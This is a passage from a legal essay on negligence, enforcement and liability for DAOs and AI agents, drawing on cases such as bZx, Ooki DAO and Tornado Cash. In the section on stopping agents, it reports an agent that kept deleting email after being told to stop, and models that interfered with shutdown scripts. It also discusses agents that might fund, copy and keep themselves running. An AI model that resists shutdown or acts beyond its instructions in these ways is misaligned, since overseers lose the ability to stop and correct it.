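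Users' money on Ethereum was safe because the developers had already transferred the administrator keys for that blockchain to the DAO. The DAO itself said they had not yet done so for the other two blockchains.

Token holders voted on compensation about two weeks later. People who had lost the DAO's governance token would get all their tokens back, some of them over time. Everyone else received "debt tokens," which the DAO promised to buy back with 30 percent of its future revenue. The plaintiffs estimated that full repayment would take thousands of years. The voters had favored people who held the same token as they did, although that token was also the cheapest for the DAO to replace, since the DAO had issued it and had some to spare.

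### Why the judge found a duty of care plausible

To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed them a duty to take care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss. In his March 2023 order for the Southern District of California, Judge Larry Burns focused mainly on the duty, because the users had lost only money. Californians generally owe one another a duty not to cause harm carelessly, but that duty does not usually cover purely financial losses. The main exception is a "special relationship" between the two sides, which judges determine by weighing six factors.

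Burns found that all six factors favored the users. The service existed for them, so its dealings were meant to affect them. Three hacks in 2020, with initial losses of about $9 million, made another foreseeable. The users had certainly lost money, and the lack of security was closely connected to the loss. The promises of safety made the failure more blameworthy, and recognizing a duty would encourage other services to be careful.

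The defendants objected that bZx was "non-custodial," meaning users kept control of their own assets. Burns thought this distinction meaningless when one developer's keys could give access to everyone's funds. The defendants also relied on the website's terms of use, but the link to them was in small type at the bottom of the page, beneath at least eighteen other links, and users could start trading without scrolling down to it. Burns held that users had not agreed to terms they had no reason to know about. A disclaimer that users had to click to accept might have worked better.

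Part of Burns's reasoning was weaker than it looks. He repeated a promise quoted at the start of the complaint, that users need never worry about "getting hacked." The full sentence on the homepage was "Never worry about opaque centralized exchanges getting hacked or stealing your funds." That sentence boasts of avoiding a competitor's weakness, and at trial the defendants could have argued that it guaranteed nothing about bZx itself.

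On breach, the defendants cited one of Burns's earlier rulings to argue that a hack does not prove carelessness. Burns answered that the plaintiff in that case had offered no supporting facts, while these plaintiffs could point to the previous hacks, the promises, and a protection already working on Ethereum.

### Who stayed in the case

Burns let the case proceed against Kyle Kistner, one of the founders, and two investment firms, Hashed International and AGE Crypto. He dismissed the other founder, Tom Bean, because Bean lived in Georgia and the complaint showed little connection between him and California. He also dismissed bZeroX, which had dissolved before the theft, and Leveragebox, which allegedly ran the trading platform at the time of the theft. The plaintiffs had not alleged that either company held governance tokens. Burns left the plaintiffs free to try again against all three.

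Two investors, Hashed and AGE, remained in the case after the platform's operator was dismissed, because the plaintiffs sued everyone as partners and argued that anyone who held a token was a partner. The plaintiffs therefore had to show that the DAO or its developer had been careless, but not that Hashed or AGE had done anything wrong. Both firms said they had never held the tokens. Burns ruled that a denial alone could not defeat the complaint at that stage, and allowed either side to ask for evidence about whether the firms had held them.

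The ruling was one district judge's opinion on a motion to dismiss, as Proskauer pointed out at the time, and the case settled later in 2023. No court has decided whether leaving the keys with one developer was negligent, though it is hard to think of a good defense for it.

### Taking an AI agent through the four elements

In the earlier example, an AI agent turned off an office building's heating during a frost, which caused a pipe to burst and do $30,000 of damage to the shop next door.

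The building's owner clearly owed the shopkeeper a duty, because water damaged her property. A café down the street that stayed dry but lost a week's customers while workers repaired the pavement would probably recover nothing. In the decision Burns cited for the rule on financial losses, California's highest court rejected claims by businesses that lost income when a gas leak drove local residents from their homes. Much of the harm AI agents do is financial, so the six factors will often matter. They would support a duty to customers whose savings an agent was managing, but not to a stranger who lost money because the agent's trades moved the market.

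Breach depends on what a reasonable owner would have done. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless to omit a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a $200 thermostat lock would keep the building above 45 degrees whatever the agent did, and a burst pipe would cause a $30,000 loss. If the chance of a burst pipe that winter was one in 200, the expected loss was $150, and the owner could reasonably do without the lock. If the agent had already turned off the heating on two cold nights in November, the chance might be one in ten. The expected loss would then be $3,000, and leaving out the lock would be careless.

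Nobody can measure these probabilities so exactly, and judges rarely do the calculation, but it shows why an early warning matters so much. The warning gives the owner more reason to worry, while the system and the price of the lock stay the same.

To prove causation, the shopkeeper must show that the lock would probably have saved the pipe. She would lose if the boiler had also broken down that night. Arguing that the agent made the decision itself is a poor defense, because the lock's purpose was to guard against the agent's bad decisions. Burns took a similar view in *Sarcuni*, where the thief's crime did not excuse people who had allegedly failed to keep thieves out. The shopkeeper can prove loss, the last element, with invoices for the ruined stock and the repairs.

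### Unforeseen acts and familiar failures

The owner can be at fault without having been able to predict the agent's particular decision. The owner will probably argue that nobody could have predicted it, and that may be true, but everyone who runs such a system knows that it sometimes misreads data and that a cold building can flood. Similarly, in *Sarcuni*, phishing was a familiar way to steal passwords, even though nobody could have known which developer would open which attachment.

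Unpredictability can even count against a defendant. Someone who knows that an agent behaves erratically has more reason to limit what it can do.

It is hard to decide how broadly to describe the failure that the defendant had to foresee. Plaintiffs would almost never win if the defendant had to foresee this agent misreading this forecast, but deployers would be liable for almost everything if it were enough to foresee that AI agents make mistakes. A reasonable middle course is to ask whether an ordinary precaution against a known kind of failure would also have prevented this one. The thermostat lock would have stopped the agent from turning off the heating, whatever led it to try.

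*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, goes further in favor of people with physical injuries. It argues that AI systems are opaque partly because developers preferred accuracy and efficiency to predictability, so developers should not benefit from that opacity. Under its proposal, courts would readily accept that a duty existed, but would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer breached it and whether the harm was too remote. That second stage is important because a developer may have had good reasons for its choice, for example if a more predictable model would have made twice as many medical errors.

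### The programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v. B2C2*

Legal rules that depend on what a person knew are harder to apply when software made the decision. The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute over trades made at about 250 times the market rate.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to place most of the standing orders there. In April 2017, its staff changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, so it could no longer read outside prices. Orders on the exchange became scarce. The exchange's software wrongly classified two customers as unable to repay their loans and began buying Ether for them at the best price available.

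That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had written in a fallback of 10 bitcoin per Ether so that the software would always have a price to use. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per Ether, they were worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine canceled the trades the next day and argued in court that they were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 should have known about.

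Nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened, so the majority asked what Boonen knew and intended when he wrote the program. The test was whether he knew, or had reason to know, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept such an offer, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. It did not require him to foresee the exact mistake. The majority found that he had not planned to exploit anyone. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that four judges formed this majority. The fifth, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

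The majority limited their approach to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input and cannot develop their own responses. An AI model can give consistent outputs if its operator removes the randomness from its answers, but it can still develop its own responses. Boonen chose the number 10 himself, but an AI agent may set a price that no person chose.

The majority would also take into account what the person running a program learned later, up to the moment of the contract. This part of the judgment is more useful for AI agents. Suppose a deployer reads in Monday's log that its sales agent has been finding elderly customers who misread prices, and lets it continue on Tuesday. The deployer can hardly deny knowing about Tuesday's sales, even if it did not intend Monday's.

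### California's ban on blaming the machine

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." The Assembly approved the final version 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and the law took effect on January 1, 2026.

Legislators were mostly acting preemptively. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), reported no known case of a defendant using the defense successfully. Its example of an attempt was the Air Canada chatbot case, though the tribunal there was partly guessing at what the airline meant.

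TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would also exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which evidence defendants could still use, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). The law, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), expressly lets defendants make all three kinds of argument. The plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim.

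If the pipe had burst in California, the building's owner therefore could not deny responsibility on the ground that the agent acted on its own. But the owner could argue that no reasonable person would have expected the shutdown, that a plumber had left the pipe uninsulated, or that the developer had changed the model without notice. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted." Careful defendants will rephrase the forbidden argument as one about foreseeability, and judges will have to distinguish the two.

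The law may have more effect when a jury divides responsibility by percentage. A defendant can point to the fault of another "person or entity," and an AI agent is probably neither. If it is neither, the jurors would have to divide all of the blame among people and companies. They could not assign 40 percent to the software and leave the shopkeeper to bear that share.

### Three standards of fault

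AB 316 leaves the ordinary negligence standard in place. Some scholars want a different one, and the choice matters most when the deployer was careful but the agent did something foolish.

| What happened | Ordinary negligence | Objective standard for the agent's conduct | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner ignored two earlier shutdowns | Owner pays | Owner pays | Owner pays |
| The owner took care, but the agent did what no careful caretaker would do | Owner does not pay | Owner pays | Owner pays |
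| The agent lowered the heat on a reliable forecast that proved wrong | Owner does not pay | Owner does not pay | Owner pays |

Ordinary negligence encourages precautions by sparing people who took them from liability. Judges also know how to apply it to new technology. Its main weakness is that the injured person has to prove what went wrong inside somebody else's system. An expert who can analyze an agent's records might charge more than the shopkeeper's $30,000 claim is worth. She also bears the loss in the second row of the table, although she had no part in choosing the agent and the owner may have saved a caretaker's salary by using it.

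The objective standard that Ayres and Balkin propose would help a plaintiff. They note that the law sometimes requires proof of a guilty state of mind in order to protect human freedom. A public figure suing for defamation, for example, must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, because people would otherwise be afraid to speak. A program feels no such fear and has no liberty to protect, so they argue that its makers and users should not escape liability just because it lacked intentions.

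They are less clear about whose conduct to judge. If the agent has to behave like a careful caretaker, the owner pays in the second row. But for chatbots that falsely accuse people of crimes, they reject the comparison with a careless journalist and ask whether the designers took reasonable care in training, testing and filtering. That approach would give the same answer as ordinary negligence in the heating example. Their point about fear is also incomplete, because the people who run companies can fear lawsuits even if programs can't. A developer facing many defamation suits might make its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians at all.

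Others think AI agents may have intentions in some sense that matters to the law. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed strategies. It proposes factors for deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the agent a legal person. These factors could matter if an agent systematically deceived customers, since calling that careless would understate it. But an agent's apparent intention to deceive would not show that its deployer deserved punishment.

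Strict liability would make the owner pay in all three rows. American courts already apply it to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, that remain dangerous however carefully people do them. The shopkeeper would not need to prove what the owner should have done. The owner would have a reason to consider whether to use an agent at all, as well as how to use it safely.

The argument against strict liability is that it ignores whether the agent made things safer. If human caretakers flood one building in 100 each winter and agents flood one in 500, a rule that is strict only for agents would penalize owners for making the safer choice. Strict liability would also need limits, since almost every business decision costs somebody money. Strict rules work well enough for registration because a firm can find out beforehand what it has to file, but there is no list of the accidents an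 agent might cause.

For physical damage to strangers, comparing the agent's conduct with a careful person's seems the fairest of the three options. The owner isn't liable when a good decision turns out badly, and the shopkeeper doesn't have to investigate how the owner chose and supervised the software. For financial losses between businesses that could have negotiated terms, ordinary negligence and contract law are probably enough.

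### The evidence that decides a claim

Whichever standard applies, the result is likely to depend on records the defendant holds. In *Sarcuni*, the plaintiffs took most of their account of the theft from the DAO's own public statements. Its report listed the safety of funds on Ethereum among the things that "went right." That was meant to reassure users, but it also showed that the developers had a working precaution they had not finished applying.

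Logs show what an agent read, what it did and when anyone checked on it. They are less reliable evidence of why it acted, because the explanation a model writes for a decision may not match what produced it. An expert can often learn more by running the same version of the agent on the same inputs many times. If it turns off the heating in 30 of 100 trials, ordinary testing would probably have revealed the problem, but if it does so once in 10,000, even a careful owner might have missed it. This test is possible only if somebody has kept the old version of the model, its instructions and the data it received, so the shopkeeper's lawyer should demand all three immediately.

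Tests from before the accident can help either side. A deployer that tried the agent on last winter's weather data and fixed the problems it found has good evidence of care. One that ran the same test, saw the heating go off and went ahead anyway would have been better off in court without the test. This gives deployers a reason not to test, which judges can weaken by treating a failure to test as carelessness too.

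Permissions are often the easiest evidence for a jury to understand. One developer's wallet gave access to the funds on two blockchains, and jurors could see the danger without understanding cryptography. They could also ask why a heating agent needed the power to switch the boiler off when turning it down would have saved nearly as much fuel.

Ignored warnings are usually the most damaging evidence, because they undercut the claim that nobody could have known. If a tenant complained in November that an office was freezing, and the owner replied that the system was "still learning," that exchange might help the shopkeeper more than any analysis of the model.

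## Stopping the system and collecting the money

The shopkeeper beside the flooded office could prove every element of her claim and still collect nothing, while the heating agent kept running. A judgment states what a defendant owes and what it must stop doing, but to collect the money or get a program switched off, the winner usually has to reach whoever holds the accounts, keys and machines. The CFTC faced this problem even though it won everything it asked for against Ooki DAO.

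### What the Ooki judgment ordered

In June 2023, Judge Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued a default judgment imposing a penalty of $643,542. He counted three violations at $214,514 each: offering trades outside a registered exchange, acting as an unregistered broker, and failing to check customers' identities. The penalty did not depend on how many people had traded or how much they had lost.

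Orrick also issued a permanent injunction, which requires proof that a violation is likely to continue. He relied on the founders' transfer of the business to a DAO, apparently to avoid regulation, and on the allegation that the platform was still operating.

The amici objected most specifically to the third remedy, removal of the DAO's website. A default judgment can't grant a different kind of relief from what the complaint requested, because a defendant deciding whether to appear should know what it could lose. Orrick answered that the complaint had asked for an end to the violations and had described the website as the public's means of access to the trading software. He wrote that removing it "may be the only way" to give the injunction any effect.

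He had good reason to doubt that the injunction alone would work. Token holders held keys that could pause trading, so the DAO could comply, but nobody had appeared in court for it and nobody was likely to call a vote. The CFTC (2023) announced that the order also required any company hosting the website or registering its domain name to shut it down. Those companies were more likely to comply because they have offices and lawyers.

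### Whether anyone paid

There is no public sign that anyone paid the penalty, or that the CFTC pursued a token holder for it. The DAO may have had the money. The law firm Kramer Levin cited an unverified website that put the DAO's treasury at more than $3 million, over four times the penalty. But the people holding the keys had to release the funds, and the firm thought those people were probably outside the United States and unwilling to help.

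The CFTC could have tried to collect from the members. *Economic DAO Governance* (2024) concludes that Ooki's token holders would most likely be jointly and severally liable for the full amount. That may be right, but the judgment names only the DAO and, as Blockworks noted, holds no member personally liable. The CFTC would have had to identify the people behind blockchain addresses and prove in court that each was a member. It had already settled with the two founders, its easiest targets, for $250,000.

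Kramer Levin suggested that the agency might be satisfied with getting the website taken down and deterring others. A regulator can reasonably stop there, but a private creditor in the same position would have spent money to win a judgment it couldn't collect.

It is also unclear how long people kept trading. Taking down a website leaves the smart contracts on the blockchain, where a technically skilled user can still reach them with general-purpose software.

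### Code that nobody can unplug

Ooki DAO had keys, but nobody had keys to the main contracts of Tornado Cash. In August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. The listing barred Americans from dealing with it. Six users sued the Treasury, including one who had used the service to donate to Ukraine's war effort without exposing himself to Russian hackers.

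The sanctions statute, passed in 1977, lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The trial judge, Robert Pitman, agreed with the Treasury that smart contracts were property, but a federal appeals court reversed him in November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Don Willett (2024) started from the ordinary meaning of property as something a person can own. Owning something requires some control over it, including the ability to keep other people out.

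Tornado Cash's developers gave up that control in 2020. More than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that permanently removed anyone's power to change the pool contracts, which take in and pay out users' money. The DAO that the developers set up afterward could vote on optional features but could not change the pools. Willett observed that even under sanctions, the North Koreans could withdraw their money.

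The Treasury also argued that its own regulations count contracts and services as property. Willett replied that a contract needs two parties, and with an unchangeable program, there is nobody to make or accept an offer. Pitman had compared the pools to a vending machine, but a vending machine's owner can unplug it. Willett did not think the code was a service either, because a service involves human effort and the code was only a tool for providing one. His point about services is debatable, since most people would call an automatic car wash a service. But a car wash has an owner, so his main argument doesn't depend on that point.

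The decision interprets one statute, which Willett invited Congress to change. He distinguished contracts that nobody can change from those that somebody can still alter or disconnect, and he did not decide whether Tornado Cash as an organization could face sanctions. The ruling also does not protect the people behind the software from prosecution. A jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders, about nine months later.

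The Treasury then tried to limit its loss. In March 2025 it asked Pitman for a judgment covering only the unchangeable contracts, according to the DeFi Education Fund, and three days later it took Tornado Cash off the list. OFAC (2025) kept the sanctions on another founder, Roman Semenov. Government lawyers argued that there was nothing left to decide, but the users feared that the agency would list the service again. Pitman sided with the users that April. MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025) reports that he found the government's actions unlawful and barred it from enforcing the designation. DL News' *Tornado Cash prevails in court as judge bars new sanctions* describes the order as preventing the government from imposing the sanctions again.

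### What the sanctions did anyway

The sanctions could not stop the code, but they drove away most of the people using it. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) counted deposits and withdrawals on three blockchains. Before the sanctions, users were making more than 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum. Within a month of the sanctions, activity on all three blockchains had dropped by over 90 percent. The loss of users led to further losses, because the tool gives each user less privacy when fewer people use it.

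Other measurements are less dramatic. The early collapse is well established, but what happened afterward is less certain. The analytics firm Chainalysis found that the money flowing in fell by 68 percent over the first 30 days, according to Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*. *Regulating decentralized systems* (2024), published by the Swiss National Bank, also reports lasting damage, but adds that net flows (deposits minus withdrawals) returned to their old level or higher in most pools. Cristodaro and colleagues, using later data, found persistent outflows. Their abstract mentions that users came back to a limited extent after March 2025, but their results show no such recovery.

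The same Chainalysis figures show that average monthly inflows to Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, more than doubled after the United States sanctioned it. The people who ran Garantex could have closed it quickly, but they were in Russia. Nobody could close Tornado Cash's contracts, but many of its users were afraid of American law. These are only two cases, but they suggest that whether the law could reach the people mattered more than whether anybody could stop the software.

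Companies that process transactions responded unevenly. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) reports that Ethermine, a group of computer operators that had handled more Tornado Cash transactions than any other, stopped processing them. Users who could no longer open the website typed commands to the contracts directly. Ethereum later moved to a system in which operators called proposers take turns adding blocks of transactions. In Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff studied the ten largest proposers. Some consistently excluded Tornado Cash transactions, but the two largest, which together added about 40 percent of all blocks, kept accepting blocks that included them. Higher fees don't explain this, because those blocks paid 15 to 23 percent less.

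A partial refusal of this kind does little more than delay a transaction. If the proposers of 60 percent of blocks refused to include it, and a new block came every 12 seconds, the user would wait about half a minute on average.

Courts and agencies therefore act against software mainly through the businesses around it, such as the domain registrar, the web host, the exchange that turns tokens into cash, and the bank. Anyone determined enough can replace each of these, but many users won't bother. An order that drives off nine users in ten achieves most of what a regulator wants, but it doesn't help a plaintiff get her money back from the program.

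### What a persistent agent needs to keep running

The persistent agent that took a café owner's $12,000 deposit and never shipped her coffee machines would be easier to stop than Tornado Cash. People who use a smart contract pay a fee each time, so it can run for years with nobody maintaining it. An agent needs a working computer that somebody pays for every month. *Van Loon* would not help the deployer much, because the computer has an owner who can unplug it.

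| What the agent needs | Who could cut it off | How a deployer might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The company that serves it | Another provider, or open weights |
| Computing | The cloud or hosting company | A backup copy on another host, or a machine at home |
| Email, shop and domain accounts | The platforms and the registrar | New accounts under another name |
| Money | The bank, card processor or exchange | A wallet that no company controls |

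If the café owner knows who the deployer is, she should first seek an injunction against him. If he disobeys it, a judge can hold him in contempt of court and fine or jail him until he complies. The order should be specific, because many persistent programs restart on a schedule or after a crash. A deployer told only to "stop the agent" might close a window and find the agent selling again the next morning. The order should also require him to disable automatic restarts, hand over the passwords and account for any copies.

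It is less clear when a court can give orders to the companies in the table. An American injunction binds the defendant, its employees and agents, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. A host that rents servers to thousands of customers may not be acting in concert with any of them. Nobody argued this point on behalf of the companies that served Ooki DAO. A careful plaintiff would name the companies in her request for an injunction and give them a chance to respond. But she may not need a court order, because hosts and payment companies normally reserve the right to close accounts used for fraud, and a well-documented complaint could get them to do so within days.

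### Commercial models and open weights

If the coffee-machine agent uses a commercial model, the provider can close its account, which would stop the agent from choosing its next action. But the shop's checkout page is ordinary software and would keep taking deposits with nobody to answer customers. So the payment account matters at least as much as the model.

The interruption may also be short. The deployer controls the files containing the agent's instructions, records and passwords, and he might connect them to a second provider in a few minutes. That provider would see a new customer with a coffee-machine shop. Unless the providers exchange information about banned customers, the café owner has to start again with each provider.

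When a deployer runs an open-weight model on rented machines, the model company isn't involved, so the host becomes the best place to intervene. The deployer can then move to a host in another country, where the café owner may need a local court to recognize her order. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) raises the same problem for judgments against DAOs, asking how a remedy could be timely if each country has to recognize it separately.

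Open weights do have practical drawbacks for him. A large model needs expensive machines, and fewer companies rent those out. A small one can run on a desktop computer at home, where no hosting company can shut it down, but it may be too weak to run the shop well. Cutting off the agent's income would be a slow way to stop it. If its server costs $400 a month and its wallet holds $25,000 in Ether, it could pay a host that accepts cryptocurrency for about five years without another sale.

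### How people have stopped agents so far

The best-known incidents of 2025 and 2026 ended without a court order. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organizations, with the AI doing most of the work. Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. That is faster than litigation but slow compared with an automated attack. A ban also doesn't prevent a well-funded group from using another model.

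In February 2026 an AI safety researcher described how a persistent agent on her computer had begun deleting her email. It kept going after she messaged it from her phone to stop, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down. A stop instruction like hers, which the agent reads as text, is much less reliable than a control outside the agent, such as ending the process or revoking its password to the mailbox.

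Laboratory tests support that distinction. In 2025, Palisade Research found that some models interfered with a script that would have shut them down before they finished their tasks, occasionally even when instructed to allow it. The models could do this because they had permission to change the computer the script was on, but they could not have stopped a hosting company from cutting the power.

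It is still speculative that an agent will earn its own money, rent its own machines, copy itself before a shutdown and keep running without human help. Researchers have tested parts of this separately, but there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an agent doing all of it against the wishes of everyone involved. For now, a person who wants to keep an agent running despite a court order is more likely to obstruct the order than the agent is.

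### Save the records before pulling the plug

A victim who rushes to have the agent switched off can lose both the evidence and the money. The host may erase the disk when the customer's account closes. That would destroy any logs on it, and if the disk held the only copy of the key to the agent's wallet, no one could ever move the funds. The café owner should therefore first ask the host to copy the entire disk, then have the accounts frozen, and only then have the machine turned off. If the agent is still taking deposits, the payment processor can block new payments in the meantime.

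A letter asking a host or model provider to keep records is worth sending at once, but a company outside the lawsuit may be free to ignore it, so a court order is safer. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing it for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. OpenAI objected that the order intruded on the privacy of users who had no part in the case, and the duty to keep new logs ended that September. An order limited to one agent's account would raise a much smaller privacy problem.

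Even if records are preserved, the plaintiff may not get to read them. A federal privacy law generally prevents email companies from giving the contents of messages to a private litigant, even one with a subpoena. The plaintiff usually has to get the messages from the account holder through the lawsuit. It is less clear how that law applies to an agent's exchanges with a model provider.

### Reaching money that an agent holds

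Because software can't own property, the money in an agent's accounts ordinarily belongs to its deployer, or to the customers if the deployer took it by fraud. Suppose ten café owners each paid the coffee-machine shop $12,000. The card processor still holds $30,000 of the $120,000, the agent's wallet contains $50,000 in dollar-pegged tokens and $25,000 in Ether, and the agent has spent the rest on advertising and servers.

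The processor can hold back its $30,000. The main issuers of dollar-pegged tokens can freeze them at a particular address, so a court can direct an order to the issuer for that $50,000. Nobody can freeze the Ether, which moves only with the key. If the customers recover everything except the Ether and share it equally, each gets $8,000. With the key, each would get $10,500.

Plaintiffs have to act quickly, and American law makes that difficult. Under *Grupo Mexicano*, a 1999 Supreme Court decision, a federal judge generally can't freeze a defendant's assets before judgment just to preserve money for damages. A plaintiff has a better chance if she can trace particular money that the defendant took from her by fraud, because she is asking for that money back. State law sometimes allows an early seizure too. Otherwise, the deployer could empty the wallet on the day he reads the complaint.

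A judge can also appoint a receiver, a neutral person who takes control of a business and its property. This could work well for a persistent agent, because the receiver could change the passwords, stop new sales, use the agent's records to list the customers, and divide the money fairly. Without a receiver, the first café owner to win a judgment might take her full $12,000 and leave less for the other nine. But a receiver's fees could easily use up a small fund.

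Cryptocurrency projects have recovered money faster when somebody held emergency powers. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) cites StakeWise DAO, which got back $20.7 million in tokens after a theft in November 2025. Seven people with special keys destroyed the tokens the thief held and issued new ones to the DAO. An AI agent's wallet could have similar safeguards, such as a second key held by a trustee or a delay on large payments. The people holding such powers would look more like operators in a lawsuit, but they could also return the money.

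### Deployers with nothing to take

Sometimes the plaintiff finds the right person, but he can't pay what he owes. Suppose the deployer of the coffee-machine agent still owes his customers $40,000 and takes home $2,000 a month. Federal law generally lets creditors take no more than a quarter of his take-home pay, or $500 a month. At that rate, he would need six years and eight months to clear the debt, without interest. Some states protect more of a debtor's wages.

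He might file for bankruptcy instead. American bankruptcy law usually cancels an individual's debts for ordinary carelessness but not for fraud. The café owners could keep pursuing him if he had set up the shop to cheat them. If he had meant to sell real coffee machines but supervised the agent badly, bankruptcy would probably cancel their claims, even though they had lost the same amount.

*Open Problems in DAOs* notes that a DAO with a legal wrapper may be able to use the ordinary bankruptcy procedures of the place where it is registered, but that nobody yet knows how courts would treat the bankruptcy of a DAO without one. An AI agent doesn't raise this question, because its debts are really its deployer's. But a deployer can put the agent in a limited liability company with $500 in the bank. The café owners would then have a valid judgment against a registered company, but almost nothing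 to collect. To reach the man behind the company, they would have to argue that it was his alter ego.

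## Arranging beforehand who will pay

The coffee machine seller who puts his agent in a company with $500 is using a legal wrapper to avoid paying. Many DAOs have adopted wrappers for better reasons. The Ooki and Lido rulings showed token holders that they might owe an unwrapped DAO's debts as partners, and that the DAO might have nobody to defend it in court. Anyone launching an AI agent can use a similar wrapper, and has to decide how much money to leave in it for the people the agent harms.

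### Two Wyoming forms and a Cayman one

Wyoming's first form is a version of the limited liability company. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (2021), such a company may pursue profit, must keep a registered agent in the state to accept court papers, and must include in its founding document a public identifier for every smart contract that directly runs it. Members get the usual protections of a limited liability company, according to Frost Brown Todd's *Wyoming Paves Way for DAO Legal Company Status*.

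DAOs were slow to use Wyoming's 2021 law. Kramer Levin's *The Rise and Recognition of the DAO* found that none of the best-known DAOs had registered in the state by July 2022. The law also dissolved any company formed under it that went a year without approving a proposal or taking an action. Critics thought this was impractical for DAOs with quiet periods, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Alabama's DUNA Act Just Gave DAOs a Legal Identity* (2026).

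Cieplak, Wink and colleagues (2024) report in *Wyoming Adopts New Legal Structure for DAOs* that the state's second form, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, took effect in July 2024. An association needs at least 100 members with a common nonprofit purpose. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024), nobody is liable for the association's contracts or torts "merely because" they belong to it or help to manage it. Voting, which made Ooki's founders liable under the CFTC's theory, would therefore not be enough by itself to make members liable, though they are still liable for their own wrongdoing.

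Those clauses cover contracts and torts, but Ooki DAO's debt was a regulatory penalty. Another clause helps members here by providing that a judgment against the association is not by itself a judgment against a member. A federal agency could still argue that a federal statute makes a particular member directly liable.

The association may run a profitable business if it spends the profits on its nonprofit purpose. It can't pay dividends, but it can pay members reasonable amounts for services, including voting, and buy back their membership interests. If a DAO paid large voting fees every quarter, someone could argue that the fees were a way of sharing profits. A court that agreed the DAO's purpose had never been nonprofit might treat the members as partners.

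The main offshore choice is a foundation company in the Cayman Islands. Under the *Foundation Companies Act (2025 Revision)* (2025), it can operate without members if it has at least one supervisor, who can attend and vote at its meetings. It must also have a secretary licensed to provide company services. The foundation's bylaws can tell its directors to carry out token holders' votes, but the directors need to comply only if the law allows it and the foundation can afford it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticizes such arrangements for concentrating control, since a foundation's board may have the legal authority that token holders think is theirs.

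| | Wyoming DAO company | Wyoming nonprofit association | Cayman foundation company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to sue and serve | The company, through its registered agent | The association, through its agent if it named one, or an administrator, or failing both a member | The foundation, at its secretary's office |
| What members risk | Ordinarily what they put in | Ordinarily what they put in | There may be no members; token holders ordinarily owe nothing |
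| What it must disclose | Its registered agent and smart contracts | Very little to the public; members can ask for records | Its beneficial owners, under a separate law; it also keeps a register of supervisors |
| Whether it may share profit | Yes | No dividends, but reasonable pay and buybacks | Not with members as such, but beneficiaries may receive benefits |

Members can set up a nonprofit association more easily than any of the other entities, but a plaintiff will have the most trouble looking it up. If the association has not named an agent to accept legal papers and the plaintiff cannot find an administrator, the plaintiff may serve any member, so even someone with a few tokens could receive the summons.

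### Who has adopted a wrapper

Uniswap's token holders voted to adopt the nonprofit form in a ballot due to close on September 8, 2025, according to The Block's *Uniswap community votes on Wyoming legal entity to support offchain operations*. The Uniswap Foundation, which lists the change as executed, proposed it to protect voters from personal liability for collective decisions and to help them feel able to turn on the trading fee that the DAO had long left off. Without the nonprofit form, fee income would have made Uniswap look more like a for-profit business.

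The Uniswap vote moved $16.5 million worth of tokens into a fund for legal defense and tax compliance, according to the voting site Tally. Ooki DAO had no lawyer because nobody volunteered to pay for one, and the fund avoids that problem. But the fund covers the expense of fighting claims, and Uniswap did not set up a similar fund for paying them.

Nouns DAO, which auctions digital art and spends the proceeds on public projects, has used the same form, which caused practical difficulties. It told legislators in its *Public Comment on Amendments to the Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association (DUNA)* (2025) that a bank had refused it an account because the bank couldn't verify its legal status. Wyoming keeps no general register of these associations. A plaintiff could also argue that the DAO had never validly formed one, and members might need expensive discovery to prove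 otherwise. Nouns asked for optional registration. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026), in force since July 2026, mostly tidied the wording and did not add a registration option. Alabama has also adopted the form.

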